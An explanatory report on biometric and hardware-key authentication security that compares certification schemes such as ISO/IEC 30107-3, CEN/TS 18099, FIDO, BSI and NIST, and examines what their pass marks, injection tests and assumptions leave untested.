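Hardware-held keys can also defeat phishing. A fake bank website can collect a password or one-time code and pass it to the real bank within seconds. But if the key's signature covers the website's name, the real bank will reject a signature made for the fake site, even if the user doesn't notice that the site is fake.

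The opposing argument is that the hardware concentrates trust in a few parts that outsiders can hardly inspect. The face, fingerprint and PIN checks may all depend on the same chip, so a flaw in it can defeat all of them. Many products also use the same chip, so one discovery can expose millions of users at once, as with the weak TPM keys of 2017. Software updates cannot always fix such flaws. Winbond's leaking flash chips, for example, need a new design.

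The first argument is stronger for attacks over the internet. Most published hardware breaks required having the device or controlling its operating system, and a password login would usually fail under those conditions too. The 2017 flaw is the important exception, because an attacker with the public key needed neither. It is a good reason to be able to replace keys quickly and to avoid using one maker's chip everywhere.

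### What the tests cover

Certification could show a buyer which attack paths a laboratory has tried, but each scheme covers only some of the possible paths. *Injection attack* (Carta, 2025) identifies nine attack points in a biometric system. The ISO/IEC 30107 standards cover presentation attacks at the sensor, and CEN/TS 18099, a European specification that Carta edited, covers data injected just after the sensor. Neither covers the other seven points, which include the matcher, the template database and the final decision.

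Other schemes cover whole products or services. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, certifies biometric components and remote face checks. BSI has a technical guideline, TR-03166, and a protection profile, a standard set of requirements for evaluations under the international Common Criteria scheme. NIST's rules for logins are in SP 800-63B-4.

| Document | What it covers | Pass mark | Attacker assumed | Left out |
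|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 30107-3 | PAD, alone or with the matcher | None; it defines error rates to report | Someone with a copy to show the sensor | Attacks behind the sensor |
| CEN/TS 18099 | Injection detection | No percentage; the laboratory rates attacks it can repeat | Someone who replaces the sensor's data | Presentation attacks, later attack points, secure elements |
| FIDO component certification | Matcher and PAD together | At most 15% or 7% of each kind of copy accepted; false accepts below 1% or 0.01% | A stranger, or someone with one of 14 kinds of copy | Injection |
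| FIDO face verification | Selfies compared with identity documents | At most 7% of each kind of copy and under 4% overall; false accepts below 1% or 0.033% | The same | Practical injection tests |
| BSI TR-03166 | Accuracy and resistance to copies, for faces and fingers | Depends on the trust level: normal, substantial or high | Rated by attack potential | Other biometrics and other kinds of attack |
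| BSI protection profile | Matcher, PAD or both | The product's specification sets the error rates | Someone who uses the obvious copies | Vulnerability analysis, hostile administrators, malware |
| NIST SP 800-63B-4 | Login methods and the services that check them | FMR of 1 in 10,000; under 7% of copies recommended | Strangers, guessers, phishers and people with copies | A laboratory test of its own |

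The British Standards Institution can be confused with the German agency because both are abbreviated BSI. The British institution publishes CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024) in Britain, and its AI assurance schemes of October 2026 are unrelated to TR-03166.

A claim of compliance with ISO/IEC 30107-3 therefore means little without the measured rates. Biometrics Security iTC, a group that develops Common Criteria requirements, told NIST in 2023 that the relevant clause of the 2017 edition mainly defined metrics and gave little guidance on testing. The 2023 edition emphasizes a measure that combines accepted fakes with rejected genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D breaks down new biometric spoof evaluation metric RIAPAR*. This measure helps expose products that stop fakes only by rejecting many genuine users.

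Besides covering error rates, NIST's rules require PAD for faces and ban voice comparison. When a face or PIN unlocks a key, the user must scan the face or enter the PIN again at every login. This last rule addresses the weakness that Mollema used to obtain signatures during an open session. NIST does not issue certificates for these rules, but the Kantara Initiative certifies services against them. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that Kantara has published criteria for the new version.

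### What a 7% pass mark allows

FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025) limit how often a system may accept a copy of someone's biometric trait. The limit applies separately to each of 14 kinds of copy, such as one type of print or mask, tested on 15 people. This is sensible because an attacker will choose the kind that works best, and an average across all kinds could hide how often that one succeeds.

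Even so, 7% is a generous limit once the attacker can try again. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is

1 − (1 − 0.07)⁵ ≈ 30%

If a system accepts a copy, such as a mask, 15% of the time, which is FIDO's limit, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is 56%. NIST allows ten failures instead of five before a delay if the presentation attack detection (PAD) meets its requirements, which raises the chance at a 7% acceptance rate to 52%. Another 90 attempts with the minimum delay of 30 seconds would take 45 minutes and make success almost certain. In practice, a mask that has failed ten times will probably keep failing, and makers usually aim well below the limit to be sure of passing. Even so, the limit on how often copies are accepted and the limit on attempts have to be chosen together. FIDO recommends switching off attempt limits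 during biometric tests and examines them in a separate certification.

Like Android's testing guide, the FIDO Alliance warns that the false accept rate gives no information about a dedicated attack. FIDO also uses the first formula of this section to limit how many fingers a user may enrol:

1 − (1 − FAR)ᴮ ≤ 1 in 10,000

Here, *B* is the number of fingers. A sensor with a false accept rate (FAR) of 1 in 50,000 may accept up to five, but one with a FAR of 1 in 25,000 may accept only two.

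The document is inconsistent about which levels must meet the stricter FAR limit of 0.01%. Its table lists levels 1+ and 2+, with 245 test subjects, while its text lists levels 2 and 2+. The table is probably right, because level 2 requires only 25 subjects, who form 300 different pairs, far too few to demonstrate a rate of 1 in 10,000. Up to four fingers of one person may count as separate subjects, so a fingerprint test with 245 subjects could involve only 62 people.

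### A clean result against injection

In an injection test under CEN/TS 18099, by contrast, a laboratory first looks for an attack that gets through, then checks whether it can repeat the attack and rates it. Carta describes three levels, basic, substantial and high, with different requirements for the number of attacks and days of testing. Carta also warns in the slides that no system is free of vulnerabilities.

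In October 2026, injection attack detection (IAD) from the company Idemia PS blocked every attack in an evaluation by the testing laboratory BixeLab (Burt, 2026, *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation*). Such a result is more reassuring if the laboratory tried many different attacks.

ID Tech Wire (2026) reports that in another BixeLab test, a product from the company Aware stopped all 600 injection attempts, which used ten kinds of false data and four methods of attack. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate of these attacks would be below 0.5% at 95% confidence. But ten kinds and four methods make at most 40 combinations, so many attempts must have repeated an earlier combination and may not have been independent. The test also doesn't show how well the product would stop a fifth method. This matters because Borgogno and Bernardo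 defeated their hardest target only after they changed their route of attack.

A strong outer layer can also leave the next one untested. In a 40-day evaluation by the laboratory Ingenium, described by the vendor iProov (2026), the testers could not establish any route for injection, so they never delivered their synthetic faces and deepfakes. This result supports the protection of the route, but it gives no estimate of how well iProov's software would recognize the fakes if someone later found a way in. That estimate is needed to calculate the chance that an attack would get past both layers.

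Standards and accreditation for injection tests are still developing. According to Biometric Update's *BixeLab testing activity highlights expansion of biometric assurance*, the US laboratory accreditation programme did not yet accredit injection tests to CEN/TS 18099 when BixeLab tested a product from Advance.AI, so the laboratory described its work as closely aligned with the specification. The international successor, ISO/IEC 25456, is unfinished and will probably score attacks by their complexity.

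Qualified trust service providers, which provide legally recognized electronic signatures and similar services in the EU, must have their biometrics tested by the end of 2026, according to *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS* (Singal, 2026). The rules, from the European standards body ETSI, cover presentation attacks, injection attacks and the matcher's performance.

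The most direct defence against injection would be for cameras to prove the origin of their data cryptographically. Experts quoted in Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* say that this is possible, but that regulators are unlikely to require it soon. SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), the Swedish edition of CEN/TS 18099, excludes the evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms such as secure elements, so a buyer of such a camera would need a separate evaluation of the part that holds its key. FIDO's face verification programme is currently even less demanding, because the laboratory checks only the makers' documentation of their protection against injection.

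### Assumptions that exclude an attack

A certificate can depend heavily on its assumptions. Several assumptions in BSI's *Biometric Mechanisms Protection Profile (BMPP)* (2021) exclude from consideration attacks that researchers have carried out on real products.

| Assumption in the profile | Attack that violates it |
|---|---|
| Nobody can bypass the capture device by technical means | CyberArk's forged infrared camera |
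| The administrator is well trained and not hostile | Faceplant |
| The surrounding system protects the integrity of stored templates | Face Swap |
| The surrounding system is free of malicious software | Mollema's signatures from an open session |
| Only authorized administrators have physical access to the hardware, apart from the sensor | Resetting the TPM's count of wrong PINs |

These exclusions are deliberate. The profile omits the vulnerability analysis that Common Criteria evaluations normally include, and BSI considers it suitable only where assurance about a system's basic functions is enough. A supervised terminal at a guarded door might meet the profile's assumptions, but a laptop that an employee uses on a train does not. A certificate under this profile would therefore not show that the laptop's face login can resist a thief or an administrator.

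BSI also chose not to adopt the full set of metrics in ISO/IEC 30107-3, because it considers them unsuitable for this kind of security certification. A rate averages over the copies a laboratory happened to make, but an attacker needs only one copy that works and can then repeat the attack.

None of the biometric tests in these schemes measures accelerator leaks or memory faults. ISO/IEC 30107-3 and CEN/TS 18099 each cover a single attack point, and neither covers these two weaknesses. FIDO's pass marks and TR-03166 concern accuracy and resistance to copies. BSI's profile requires a product to delete sensitive data from memory after use, but deletion would not stop GATEBLEED, which measures delays, or Rowhammer, which changes data still in use. NIST requires hardware isolation for keys that must not leave the device, but sets no test for the processor that runs the matcher.

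Evaluations of smart cards and other security chips often include power measurements and deliberately induced faults. They can show that the chip holding the key resists such attacks, but the face network usually runs elsewhere. A working draft of CEN's *European requirements for biometric products* has a chapter on evaluating products based on machine learning, which would be a natural place to require tests of the accelerator and memory.
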